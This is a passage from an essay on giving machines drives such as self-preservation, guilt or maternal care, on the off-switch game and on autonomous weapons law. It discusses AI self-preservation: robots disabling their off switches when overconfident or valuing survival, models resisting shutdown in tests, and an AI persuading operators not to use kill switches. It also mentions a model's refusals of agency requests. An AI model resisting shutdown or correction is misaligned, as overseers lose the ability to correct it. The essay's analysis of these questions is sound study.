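Fisher wants to limit self-preservation, but the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio would make it the machine's overarching goal. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), they complain that researchers often treat intelligence as the ability to achieve goals without asking whose goals they are. They propose robots that regulate their own internal state, as animals regulate their temperature and blood sugar. According to Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, such a robot would sense threats to its existence and have to develop feelings to guide it away from them.

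Man and Damasio look to soft robotics for suitable bodies. Engineers have made artificial skins that detect damage at many points, and materials that repair themselves. In the simplest version, battery charge and skin damage would replace blood sugar and temperature in Keramati and Gutkin's drive formula.

Man, Damasio and Hartmut Neven tested part of the idea in 2022, with neural networks that sorted pictures of handwritten digits and clothes. Each network's inputs and classifications changed how fast its own artificial neurons learned, so its decisions affected its own workings. When the researchers kept changing which label went with which picture, these networks adapted better than ordinary ones, and their advantage was greatest when the changes came fastest. This shows that self-regulation can help a machine cope with change, though not that the network felt anything. A programmer might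 get a similar benefit by adjusting an ordinary network's learning rate whenever its errors increased.

The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built a self-regulating machine, the homeostat, in the middle of the twentieth century. It could restore its own balance after a disturbance, but few people would say that it had feelings. Man and Damasio claim only that their machines might, under certain conditions, acquire something akin to feelings.

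The greater danger is that the proposal might work as intended. A robot whose main goal was survival would keep protecting itself even after its task was done. At the barrier, it would have a reason to leave its post when its battery ran low, and to fire at any vehicle that might damage it. Regulating its own body would not make it care about the ambulance crew, so its designers would have to add that concern separately.

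### Guilt that locks weapons

Ronald Arkin, a robotics professor at Georgia Tech, looked for a way to make a robot respond to harm it causes to others, in research funded by the US Defense Department. His design includes a governor, which blocks forbidden attacks, and an adaptor, which changes the robot's behaviour after an attack. In the version that he and Patrick Ulam described in 2009, guilt is a number that rises when an attack does more harm to civilians or their property than the robot had predicted. Each class of weapons has a limit, and once guilt exceeds it, the robot can't use those weapons for the rest of the mission. As guilt rises, the robot loses its most destructive weapons first.

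Suppose a robot's missiles lock when its guilt passes 5, its machine gun locks when its guilt passes 15, and each unpredicted civilian death adds 4. The robot launches a missile strike expecting to harm no civilians, but the strike kills two. Guilt rises to 8, and the missiles lock. If the machine gun then kills two more, guilt reaches 16 and the gun locks too.

In *Could Artificial Morals and Emotions Make Robots Safer?*, LaGrandeur (2015) objects that this kind of guilt takes effect only after an atrocity. Arkin admits this but expects the robot to learn to avoid similar situations. LaGrandeur replies that few battlefield situations are identical, so a literal-minded robot might have to commit many atrocities before it had learned enough.

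He also criticises Arkin for reducing guilt to a variable that is either true or false, when human guilt has degrees. The 2009 version partly meets this objection because its guilt accumulates, although each class of weapons is still either locked or not. But the running total doesn't distinguish a careless shot from bad luck, and it leaves out most of what guilt does in people. A soldier who feels guilty usually knows whom he has wronged and may try to make amends.

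In practice the adaptor works more like a fuse than a conscience, which makes it easier to test. Engineers can check whether the missiles lock at the right number without knowing what, if anything, the robot feels. Its weak point is the casualty count, because the guilt value doesn't rise if smoke hides the bodies. The value also doesn't rise if the robot predicts ten civilian deaths and causes ten, so the governor has to stop that attack. Locking the missiles could also endanger soldiers who were relying on them.

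### A mother's care

At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton proposed giving AI a much stronger motive, "maternal instincts" (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). He expects any capable AI agent to try to stay alive and gain control, and he thinks that people can't dominate something more intelligent than themselves. The only example he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother.

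He gave a fuller account to Zhao (2025), in *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*. Evolution gave babies this control in several ways. A mother can't bear to hear her baby cry, hormones reward her for looking after it, and she genuinely cares about it. Hinton rejects kill switches because a cleverer AI could talk the person in charge out of using one. He wants an AI that could take over but wouldn't want to. It might be able to rewrite its own code, but he argues it wouldn't delete its concern for us, just as most mothers would refuse to switch off their maternal instincts because their babies would suffer.

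This is a good argument if the AI already cares about us in the right way. If it had a slightly mistaken idea of what is good for us, the same reasoning would lead it to keep that idea. It might then stop us from correcting the mistake, as a mother stops a child from running into the road.

Critics doubt that anyone could build such an instinct. TechCentral.ie cites the philosopher Paul Thagard, who points out that a mother's care depends on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers lack. Care might work by other means, but Hinton has not explained what those would be. He admitted that the technical details were unclear, according to zhangxinyue (2025). BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI* describes a later talk in which he called the proposal "the best I can do here, so far".

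Human mothers are also a less reliable model than he suggests. Futurism's *Mommy Issues* questions whether there is a maternal instinct to copy. The anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy has collected evidence that mothers' commitment varies with their circumstances, including how much help they have. In some eighteenth- and nineteenth-century European cities, parents left large numbers of babies at foundling homes, where most died. A mother who loves her own baby may also care little about other people's.

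The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who spoke at the same conference, objected to the framing and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. She has a point, because a baby has only limited control over its mother. It can make her get up at night, but she decides where it lives and what it eats. Hinton could answer that being well looked after is better than being replaced, which is the alternative he foresees. Cybernetic Forests' *Thoughts on Hinton* rejects that forecast and complains that people accepted the danger on his word alone. Tests in which models resisted shutdown now provide some evidence of the danger, but they don't establish that replacement is the only alternative to being looked after.

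In *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, Balogh (2026) studied whether care can survive further learning in a small simulated world. A "child" network earns rewards for its own task, but people sometimes ask it for water, which may be poisoned. A separate measure grades every action by the harm it does and the chances to help that it leaves open. Suppose someone is thirsty, the water is poisoned and two steps remain. Giving the water scores 0. Carrying on with its own task scores 0.2, because too little time would then remain to help safely. Replacing the water scores 1. If any action scores at least 0.5, the system blocks any that score less, so the network has to replace the water.

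Making harmful actions less rewarding would not be enough. If the system cut their reward to a tenth, an offer of 1,000 for the network's own task would still be worth 100, compared with the 3 it earns in thanks for bringing clean water. The block prevents harmful actions however large the reward.

Balogh proves that this protection survives further learning if people define harm correctly and describe every relevant kind of situation, and if nothing tampers with the block. Two simultaneous requests for water were enough to make the old grades unreliable. There is no general result on whether the network would choose to keep the block, which is the part of Hinton's proposal that most needs support. The network has learned to recognise harm, but its own reward can still favour causing harm, and the block then stops the network from doing so. This arrangement is closer to Arkin's governor than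 to a mother who wants to help.

### An AI that only answers questions

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, would rather build an AI without drives. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that explains the world but doesn't act in it. One part would generate theories to explain the available data and estimate how probable each theory is. Another would use all the plausible theories to answer questions, also in the form of probabilities.

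Such a system, if asked about the ambulance, might give a 90 percent probability to failed brakes and 10 percent to an attack. If an attack would have an 80 percent chance of killing someone in the camp, the system would put the risk of deaths from holding fire at 8 percent. It has no stake in what the guard does with this answer. Bengio also wants to use the system as a guardrail for AI agents, blocking any action whose probability of serious harm is above a set limit.

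At the barrier, a 5 percent limit on the risk of death would block both choices. Firing has a 90 percent chance of killing an innocent crew, and holding fire has an 8 percent chance of letting people in the camp die. Somebody still has to judge how to compare these harms. A guardrail like this works better when one of the options, usually doing nothing, is safe.

It may also be hard to keep the system from becoming an agent. A user could write software that queries the system for the action that would best achieve some aim, takes that action, reports the result and repeats the process. Together, the system and the software would pursue the aim, even though the system alone has none. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that people will have strong reasons to do this, because agents are more useful than tools that only give advice. Predictions can also change what they predict, as when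 a forecast that a bank will fail starts a run on it. If developers reward a system for accurate forecasts, it could learn to favor self-fulfilling ones. They can try to prevent this by having it predict what would happen if nobody saw the forecast.

### A machine that is unsure what people want

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, proposed machines whose only aim is to satisfy human preferences. They would begin without knowing what those preferences are and learn about them from what people do. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, including Russell, had already worked out when such a machine would let people switch it off.

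In the game, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, a human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Suppose the robot thinks that the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4, and that the human knows which. Its expected results are:

- Act: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2
- Switch itself off: 0
- Defer to the human: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

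Deferring to the human is the robot's best option because the human will stop the action only if it is bad. If the switch instead went off at random half the time, it would stop good and bad actions equally often. Deferring would then be worth −1, which is better than acting (−2) but worse than the robot switching itself off (0).

People make mistakes, however. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, deferring is worth 6(1 − e) − 8e, or 6 − 14e. This falls to 0 when e is 3/7, or about 43 percent. If the human errs more often than that, the robot should switch itself off without asking. The more confident the robot is that its action is good, the fewer mistakes it takes to make deferring a bad choice:

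| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a human who never errs | Human error rate at which deferring stops being best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | Any above 0 |

A robot that is certain it knows what people want gains nothing by deferring even to a perfect human, and if the human might make a mistake, it does better to disable its off switch. Sometimes we would want this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the child switch it off. But a robot that is wrongly certain would also keep its designers from switching it off. Making robots as unsure as possible doesn't solve the problem, because a robot with no idea what people want can't tell which action to propose.

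*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) treats the action's value as drawn at random and seen only by the human. At the barrier, however, the machine may have seen smoke from the ambulance's brakes, while the officer on the telephone knows only what the machine tells him. There may also be no time to ask him. The game also gives being switched off a value of 0, but people could die if a gun shuts down in front of a real attacker.

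Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge another limit. In their game, the robot can learn about the human's preferences only from whether the human uses the off switch. If it had other sources, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed from those sources and then decide for itself. It would also have less reason to defer as it learned more. Ryan Carey added in 2018 that if designers give a robot mistaken assumptions about what people might want, it can become confident in a wrong answer and resist correction.

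The game also shows how a survival drive would change the robot's behavior. Suppose the human never errs and the robot counts being switched off as a loss of v. If the action is good, acting and deferring have the same result. If the action is bad, acting yields −20 and deferring yields −v. Once v is above 20, the robot does better to disable its switch, even if it thinks the action is probably bad. A designer who gave Russell's robot the kind of body that Man and Damasio propose would therefore have to make sure it never valued its own survival more than avoiding the harm it might do.

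### Making something that can suffer

A machine with a real fear of death might be harmed by its own design, even if it never hurt anyone. In 2021 the philosopher Thomas Metzinger called for a global ban, until 2050, on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. He argued that we don't understand suffering well enough to know whether we are causing it in machines, and that copying those machines could increase it enormously. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that a frightened robot can suffer, and an army makes 10,000 copies of it. The expected number of suffering robots is 100, although probably either all of them would suffer or none would.

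Man and Damasio's project would be an obvious target for the ban, since they hope their machines will help scientists investigate consciousness and feeling. LaGrandeur similarly worries that if Arkin's robots could feel guilt in all its degrees, they might suffer and even try to destroy themselves. Hinton's proposal has the same difficulty, although people discuss it less. A mother responds to her baby partly because she finds its crying unbearable, and an AI that really shared this reaction would feel distress that we had built into it for our own benefit. Hinton believes AI systems already have subjective experiences, though he concedes that most people disagree.

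People who think feelings require a living body can reply that the ban would protect nobody and delay useful research. Others accept the danger but reject the ban. Aman Agarwal and Shimon Edelman argued in 2020 that it may be possible to design conscious machines that don't suffer. In 2025 Patrick Butlin and Theodoros Lappas proposed principles under which research on AI consciousness could continue, with preventing mistreatment as one of its main aims. Without such research, we may never learn which machines need protection. It is also hard to say who "knowingly risks" creating consciousness when scientists disagree about what produces it.

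These are good reasons to doubt a ban on the whole field, but they don't justify giving a weapon real fear. A robot can return to its charger because a number is low, and Arkin's adaptor can lock a missile because a number is high. If signals like these are enough, adding real fear would risk suffering for no benefit. If only real fear would make a machine careful, and someone succeeded in building it, the machine at the barrier would be able to suffer. Its builders would then have to consider whether it was owed some of what a human guard is owed, such as relief at the end of a shift and the chance to surrender.

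## Weapons that have no fear, anger or wish to live

Nobody would owe rest or mercy to a weapon that felt nothing, and some roboticists think such a weapon would also treat people better than frightened soldiers do. Ronald Arkin, who designed the guilt mechanism that locks a robot's weapons, makes the best-known argument for this. In *Ethical Robots in Warfare*, he argues that people have not evolved to function in battle, whereas engineers can build robots for it. His opponents reply that a machine without fear also lacks mercy, that nobody can punish it, and that it may not understand the law it must obey.

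### Arkin's case

A soldier who can't tell whether a man is carrying a rifle or a shovel may die if he waits to find out. A robot in his place would risk only itself, so its commander could have it wait, move closer or draw the man's fire. Arkin writes that robots do not need self-preservation "as a foremost drive, if at all". In *Counterpoint*, Arkin (2015) describes this approach as replacing "Shoot first and ask questions later" with "First do no harm".

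Robots also need not feel the anger and fear that Arkin blames for many crimes in war. He adds that they could avoid "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress fit new information to what they already believe. His example is the USS Vincennes, a warship whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The crew mistook the airliner for a fighter descending towards them, although the ship's instruments showed it climbing. Arkin also expects robots to have better sensors than people, to combine reports from many sources faster, and to watch the soldiers they serve with and report any crimes.

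Engineers would still have to achieve most of these advantages, but machines lack fear without any engineering. In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, Sharkey (2012) mocks people who present this as an accomplishment. When a Pentagon official praised robots for never being hungry or afraid, Sharkey remarked that the same is true of a landmine and of his washing machine. A landmine also has no drive to preserve itself, and it kills whoever steps on it.

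Machines that feel no fear still make mistakes. In March 2003 the software of a US Patriot missile battery classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The battery's crew, who had about a minute to decide, shot the jet down and killed both airmen. Fear may have made the crew quicker to fire, but the software made the original error.

The argument about waiting also works only if the shooter alone is in danger. A robot searching an otherwise empty house can let a suspect fire first. At the barrier, waiting also endangers the people in the camp, and the robot being expendable doesn't protect them.

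Arkin expects robots to behave better than soldiers do, though not perfectly. He would restrict them to narrow missions such as clearing rooms, countering snipers or guarding the edge of a demilitarised zone. He would use them alongside soldiers, in wars between states and not against insurgents, and with a way for people to override them. He supports a moratorium on such weapons until researchers find out whether they would save civilians, but not a permanent ban.

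### What soldiers in Iraq reported

Arkin's evidence about people includes a survey of 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines serving in Iraq, which US Army medical experts carried out between late August and early October 2006. It was the first of the Army's wartime mental-health surveys to ask about ethics. According to the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*, 10 percent said they had mistreated noncombatants or damaged property unnecessarily, and fewer than half said they would report a team member for unethical behaviour. The Sun Journal gives the survey's figures on torture.

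| View expressed | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Troops should treat noncombatants with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Torture should be allowed to save a comrade's life | 41% | 44% |
| Torture should be allowed to get important information from insurgents | 36% | 39% |

Karama's *U.S. Marines unlikely to report civilian abuse* (2007) reports that, according to the Army's acting surgeon general, soldiers with high levels of anger, heavy combat experience or symptoms of mental illness were nearly twice as likely to mistreat noncombatants. This finding best fits Arkin's case, but it doesn't show that anger caused the mistreatment. Soldiers who had seen heavy fighting may have been angrier and also had more occasions to use force on civilians.

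Even if anger and strain did cause the whole difference, removing them might not prevent most of the abuse. Suppose a third of the troops were in the high-risk groups and were twice as likely as the rest to mistreat someone. If the overall rate were 10 percent, it would be 15 percent in those groups and 7.5 percent among the others. Removing anger and strain would then lower the overall rate to 7.5 percent. The remaining mistreatment would have other causes, such as contempt for civilians, bad orders or carelessness.

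The survey supports Arkin's premise that soldiers often fail to follow the law, though it relied on what they chose to admit, and the offences ranged from damaging property to hitting and kicking people. Sharkey points out that it provides no evidence of how a machine would behave, and would rather spend the money on ethical training and closer supervision of soldiers. Commanders could also send them home sooner. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Report highlights effects of repeat deployments on US soldiers*, the researchers found that longer deployments increased the risk of psychological problems.

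Soldiers' reluctance to report comrades supports one of Arkin's proposals fairly directly. If a robot recorded what a patrol did, loyalty would not stop it from reporting what happened. Arkin admits that soldiers might not accept the robot. It also wouldn't need a gun to record them, so this advantage is no reason to arm it.

### Mercy, refusal and punishment

The figures from Iraq cover wrongdoing, but not the times a soldier could lawfully have killed someone and chose not to. George Orwell described one such moment from the Spanish Civil War, when an enemy soldier ran along the top of a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell had come to shoot fascists, but he didn't fire because the man was visibly a fellow creature. The law of war would have allowed him to shoot, and a robot that obeyed the law perfectly might well have done so.

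Arkin argues elsewhere that a robot shows compassion for civilians and the wounded if it keeps strictly to the laws of war. Sharkey answers that this is like calling a refrigerator compassionate because it has never stopped his children from taking food. He is right that "compassion" is the wrong word, but a wounded man whom the robot spares is no worse off because it feels none. The more serious problem is that a robot that only followed the law would not show mercy like Orwell's, which went beyond it. Designers could add some of this restraint, for example by having a robot hold fire on anyone who is running away unarmed, and the robot could apply it more evenly than soldiers do. But the designers would have to choose the cases in advance, and few would have thought to include a man holding up his trousers as he ran.

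Soldiers can also refuse criminal orders. In March 1968, while American troops were killing hundreds of villagers at My Lai in Vietnam, the helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson landed between the troops and a group of survivors. He told his crew to fire on the Americans if they attacked the villagers. Arkin says that robots must also have "the right to refuse an order" that is unethical. But the government that gives the order will usually also control the robots' software, so a ruler who wanted to massacre a crowd could first have an engineer remove the robots' ability to refuse.

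Even if most soldiers obey, as most did at My Lai, a ruler who relies on people needs many of them to cooperate. If each of 50 soldiers has an independent 5 percent chance of refusing, the chance that at least one will refuse is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 percent. Fifty robots running the same program with the same information will probably all refuse or all obey, so the chance that any refuse stays near 5 percent. Real soldiers influence each other, so 92 percent is too high. One refusal may not stop a massacre, but it can produce a witness, as it did in Thompson's case.

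A machine with no wish to live has no reason to fear a court martial. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that a just war requires someone who can fairly answer for each death, and that for an autonomous weapon there may be nobody. The machine can't suffer punishment, and its programmer and commander may not have been able to foresee what it did. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller reply that societies already accept such gaps in responsibility with other technologies if the risk is low enough. A state could also make the commander answer for whatever the weapon does. The commander might think this unfair, but would have a strong reason to check the weapon before switching it on.

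### "Without morality or mortality"

Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who investigated unlawful killings for the United Nations, objected to autonomous weapons even if they obeyed the law. Writing in 2016 about their use by police, he argued that a machine "without morality or mortality" can't understand what it means to use force against a person. He concluded that another human being must make a new decision each time. His point about mortality resembles Jonas's claim that things matter only to beings that can die, which doesn't easily explain why things matter to Zeus, who is immortal. But Heyns could drop that point and still argue that a killer should understand what he is taking away.

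In *Killer Robots and Human Dignity*, Lim (2019) reconstructs this as an argument about emotion. It holds that a killer without emotion kills disrespectfully, that killing disrespectfully is wrong, and that autonomous weapons have no emotion. He gives four replies to it.

The first reply comes from the philosopher Dieter Birnbacher, who thinks people under attack don't care whether whoever drops the bomb understands the value of life. Lim doubts this, because someone can suffer an indignity without noticing it. In the film *The Truman Show*, a man's whole life is a television programme, and this humiliates him even while he doesn't know about it.

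Lim also points out that soldiers in battle rarely have time or calm to reflect on the gravity of each killing. If respect requires such reflection, most killing by soldiers is disrespectful too. This is a good answer to an argument about feelings, but it doesn't fully answer Heyns, who asked for a human decision. An exhausted gunner who fires without much thought has still decided about the person in front of him. A commander who sends out an autonomous weapon decides only about a kind of target, and may never learn who died. The difference is one of degree, since an officer who orders an artillery barrage doesn't know either.

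Lim's third reply is that emotion can make killing less respectful. In July 2007, a gunner in a US Apache helicopter over Iraq mistook a journalist's camera for a gun and killed a group of people, two of whom worked for Reuters. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett suggests that the gunner's feelings made a neutral object look threatening. She offers this as only one explanation, and a machine with poor image recognition could make the same mistake without feeling anything. Lim's stronger, more general point is that a soldier who kills out of terror sees the other person as little more than an obstacle to his own survival.

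Lim argues that machines might one day have emotions, because nothing shows that only living tissue can produce them. This would answer Heyns but weaken Arkin's case, since a machine that could feel the gravity of killing might also feel fear or rage. Its designers would have to give it a sense of that gravity without the fear or rage.

In *A case for “killer robots”*, Ognjen Arandjelović (2023) uses the appeal to compassion to argue for these weapons rather than against them. Killing often leaves soldiers with lasting psychological damage, so he thinks it kinder to give the task to something that can't suffer. This argument has some force if the number of killings stays the same. But the distress also discourages people from killing, and an army that no longer had to treat traumatised soldiers might kill more readily.

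### The easy and the hard proportionality problem

The two principles of the law of war that matter most for machines are distinction and proportionality. Distinction requires attackers to direct force at combatants and military objects, not civilians. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive relative to the military advantage. Sharkey thinks robots can't comply with either. His example for distinction is the Israeli Harpy, a flying weapon that searches for radar signals and dives onto any radar that isn't in its database of friendly ones. It can't tell whether the radar is part of an anti-aircraft battery or on the roof of a school.

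Sharkey divides proportionality into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem is how to do the least harm to civilians once someone has decided to attack, by choosing the right weapon and aiming it well. The US military already has software for this. If there are 200 children in a school near the target, the software might find a bomb that kills 50 of them instead of all of them. The hard problem is whether to attack at all when 50 children will die. To decide that, someone has to know what destroying the target would achieve, and whether the anger it caused would help the enemy more than losing the target would hurt them.

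Sharkey thinks Arkin's claim that robots could calculate proportionality better than people is true of the easy problem at most. People are arguably not good at the hard problem either. No unit measures both children's lives and military advantage, and two experienced commanders may give very different answers. But their disagreement is not a reason to prefer a machine's answer, because somebody would have to tell the machine how to make the comparison.

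A better answer is for a commander to decide beforehand when killing would be justified. The philosopher Susanne Burri argued in 2018 that an autonomous weapon need not be capable of sophisticated moral reasoning if a conscientious officer uses it only where it can recognise conditions that justify killing. An officer might, for example, set a warship's guns to shoot down any missile that approaches it in open sea. This works less well where the value of a target changes. A bridge may be vital until the enemy has crossed it and useless afterwards, but a weapon launched before the crossing would still be relying on the earlier assessment.

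Sharkey also argued that the law defines a civilian only as someone who is not a combatant, a definition that nobody could translate into computer code. That was a strong objection to the programs of 2012, but language models apply many words that nobody has defined for them. They may do this better with written descriptions than with images from a dusty camera, and the experiments on rules and purposes tested only written descriptions.

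### Whether the law of war can be codified

The regress of rules for applying rules did not show that machines can't apply the law, but writing the law down for them might still be impossible in practice. In *LAWS and the Law* (2024), Kevin Schieman, who teaches at the US Military Academy, identifies three difficulties.

He calls one of them heterogeneity, because the rules are of very different kinds. A computer instruction such as "if the value is 1, write 0 and move the tape right" specifies one act for one condition. "Treat people with respect" covers countless acts without describing any. Laws of war lie between the two, and some forbid while others permit. The rules also get their authority from different sources. Children easily learn that a parent's order binds them differently from the rules of a game, but a programmer would have to state the difference exactly.

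The semantic difficulty is that the law depends on words with no fixed meaning. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions requires forces at sea or in the air to "take all reasonable precautions" to spare civilians. How much this rule forbids depends on how high a standard "reasonable" sets. Schieman compares this with teaching his son not to hit people. Schieman probably means that the boy may hit someone who is hurting him, but he finds it hard to say exactly when.

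Global reasoning means applying many rules together. The Geneva Convention of 1949 protects medical vehicles that display a red cross or red crescent. In campaigns against insurgents, armies have often let soldiers fire on unmarked vehicles, even when these seemed to be helping the wounded, because fighters used such vehicles to recover weapons and intelligence. The convention's wording doesn't cover an unmarked van full of injured people, although protecting them would serve its purpose. The decision to fire depends on how the commander weighs the mission against the wounded, and different levels of command may weigh these differently.

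Schieman considers the objection that commanders need only a machine whose behaviour conforms to the law, whether or not it follows the law in the fuller sense. He has some sympathy with this, but he fears that a machine trained on examples of lawful conduct would learn only something close to the law. It might learn that attacking civilians is wrong in ordinary circumstances, whereas the law forbids it in all circumstances. The two rules would agree until an unusual case arose, and nobody can yet read a trained network well enough to be sure which one it has learned.

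Schieman also expected trained systems to cope badly with cases unlike their training examples. Language models did better in more recent tests, taking account of both a rule's text and its purpose even in new stories. Developers can also put the law itself in a model's input, which weakens his contrast between machines that represent a rule and machines that have only learned a pattern. But his worry about unusual cases remains, because a model can quote the ban on attacking civilians correctly and still misapply it, as the Polish exam candidates did with real statutes.

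### Acting for the right reasons

The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser gave two arguments against autonomous weapons in 2015. One is that moral judgment is not codifiable, so no program could exercise it. The other would apply even to a machine that always decided correctly:

1. Someone who decides whether to kill should act for the right reasons.
2. Acting for a reason requires a belief or a desire.
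3. Something that runs on algorithms has neither.
4. So even a machine that never killed the wrong person would lack something that we should demand of whoever kills.

They compare such a machine to a sociopathic soldier who does nothing wrong because his orders happen to be decent. Most people would be uneasy about him even if he never harmed a civilian.

Arandjelović rejects both arguments. He thinks the only reason nobody can codify moral judgment is that people judge inconsistently and disagree with each other. If so, requiring a machine's judgment to be uncodifiable would make human imperfection the standard. He is right that inconsistency is not a virtue, but inconsistency doesn't explain why McDowell's thoughtful person couldn't codify a view that never changed. His better reply is that interpretation is itself a physical process in the brain, so a machine might be capable of it too.

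He answers the argument from reasons by saying that a reason is just stored knowledge that moves an agent to act, so connections between artificial neurons could embody one just as well as connections between living neurons. He also says that few soldiers understand the moral case for the war they are fighting. But a standard that few soldiers meet could still be right.

A simpler objection is that the victims of war are owed good outcomes rather than good motives. Suppose one force would kill ten civilians in a town with the best of motives, and another would kill five with no motives. The townspeople would surely choose the second. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser could agree and still say that something is missing, but it is hard to see why the lack of motives should matter as much as five lives.

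Motives matter as evidence of what an agent will do next. The sociopathic soldier worries us because he behaves well only under a decent commander, and under a brutal one he might do anything. The same worry about a machine is about how it would behave under different orders and in different places, which engineers can test to some extent. Burri thinks the comparison fails because the soldier is a flawed agent whom someone else keeps in check, whereas the machine in the argument is assumed to make no mistakes.

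Arandjelović also claims that such weapons would lead to fewer and less deadly wars, because two armies of robots could fight without killing anyone and a country without robots would see that resistance was hopeless. But a government whose robots had lost might send soldiers or attack the enemy's cities. Governments may also start wars more readily when they risk fewer of their own soldiers, an objection that Arkin lists although he favours the technology.

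### Fear and understanding at the checkpoint

A rough calculation shows what fear and understanding each contribute. Suppose that 100 ambulances run the barrier over several years. In 90 of them the brakes have failed, and each of the other 10 carries a bomb. Each ambulance has two occupants, and each bomb that gets through kills five people in the camp. Of the 90 ambulances with failed brakes, 80 show signs of trouble, such as smoking brakes or a driver waving people out of the way. One of the 10 attackers imitates these signs.

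A guard who can read the signs knows that an ambulance showing them has a 1 in 81 chance of being an attack, while one without them has a 9 in 19 chance, or 47 percent. A guard who can't read them knows only that 10 percent of ambulances are attacks. Firing is the lesser harm if the chance of an attack is above 2 in 7, or about 29 percent, which was also the threshold for Fisher's robot when it put no value on itself. Fear lowers the threshold. In this example, a nervous guard fires if the chance is above 5 percent, and a panicking guard fires at everything.

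| Guard | Innocent crews killed | Bombs that get through | Innocent people killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fear, reads the signs | 10 | 1 | 25 |
| Nervous, reads the signs | 10 | 1 | 25 |
| No fear, can't read the signs | 0 | 10 | 50 |
| Nervous, can't read the signs | 90 | 0 | 180 |
| Panicking | 90 | 0 | 180 |
| One-line program | 90 | 0 | 180 |

Nervousness causes no extra deaths when the guard understands what he sees, because the signs put nearly every ambulance far from either threshold. It causes 130 more deaths when he doesn't understand. If he panics, understanding what he sees saves no one. The one-line program has no fear, but it kills as many people as the panicking guard because it applies the text of the order without estimating how likely an attack is.

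So Arkin is right that removing fear can save lives, but only if the machine can take the purpose of its order into account. The size of the benefit depends on the invented numbers. If half the ambulances carried bombs, a guard who couldn't read the signs ought to fire at all of them, and his fear would make no difference. The calculation also assumes that fear affects only the decision to fire. But fear may also distort what a guard sees, as Barrett suggests, or make him watch the road more carefully.

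### The rules at the end of 2026

The main American rule is the January 2023 version of Defense Department Directive 3000.09. It covers weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Their design must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't ban such weapons or require a person to approve each shot. "Appropriate" is as open to interpretation as "reasonable" is in the Geneva rule. An officer who sets the gun's orders each morning and one who watches every vehicle on a screen could both claim to meet the requirement.

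The Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes the language model Claude, are in dispute over who may set such limits. In February 2026 Anthropic refused a request from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to drop its restrictions on using Claude in autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026). In March the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk under two laws, which let it bar military contractors from using Claude. Anthropic challenged both decisions. In August a federal court in California struck down one of them, partly because it found the decision was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's public statements, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains.

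On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the judges found it reasonable for the Pentagon to worry that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. The evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency, though Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says Anthropic later resolved such refusals. The court held that the law doesn't require the supplier to have hostile intentions.

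This ruling complicates Arkin's proposal for machines that refuse unethical orders, because an army may see the ability to refuse as a defect. The army's concern is also reasonable, since a machine that wrongly refuses to fire can get soldiers killed. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. The court had not decided by 20 November, though Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected it to grant the request.

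No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. In November 2026, members of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva to decide whether to begin negotiating one. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention works by consensus, so a single objection can block a proposal. Early on 21 November, the delegates compromised by giving a group of government experts two years to draw up an international instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

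The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the outcome. It wants states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. A ban on unpredictable weapons would not necessarily rule out the commander's lots, since a machine can vary its patrols at random while keeping to fixed limits on whom it attacks. The ban on targeting people would be harder to apply at the barrier, because the gun's sensors are set to detect vehicles, but every vehicle has someone inside.

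## Command and nuclear decisions by machines with nothing to lose

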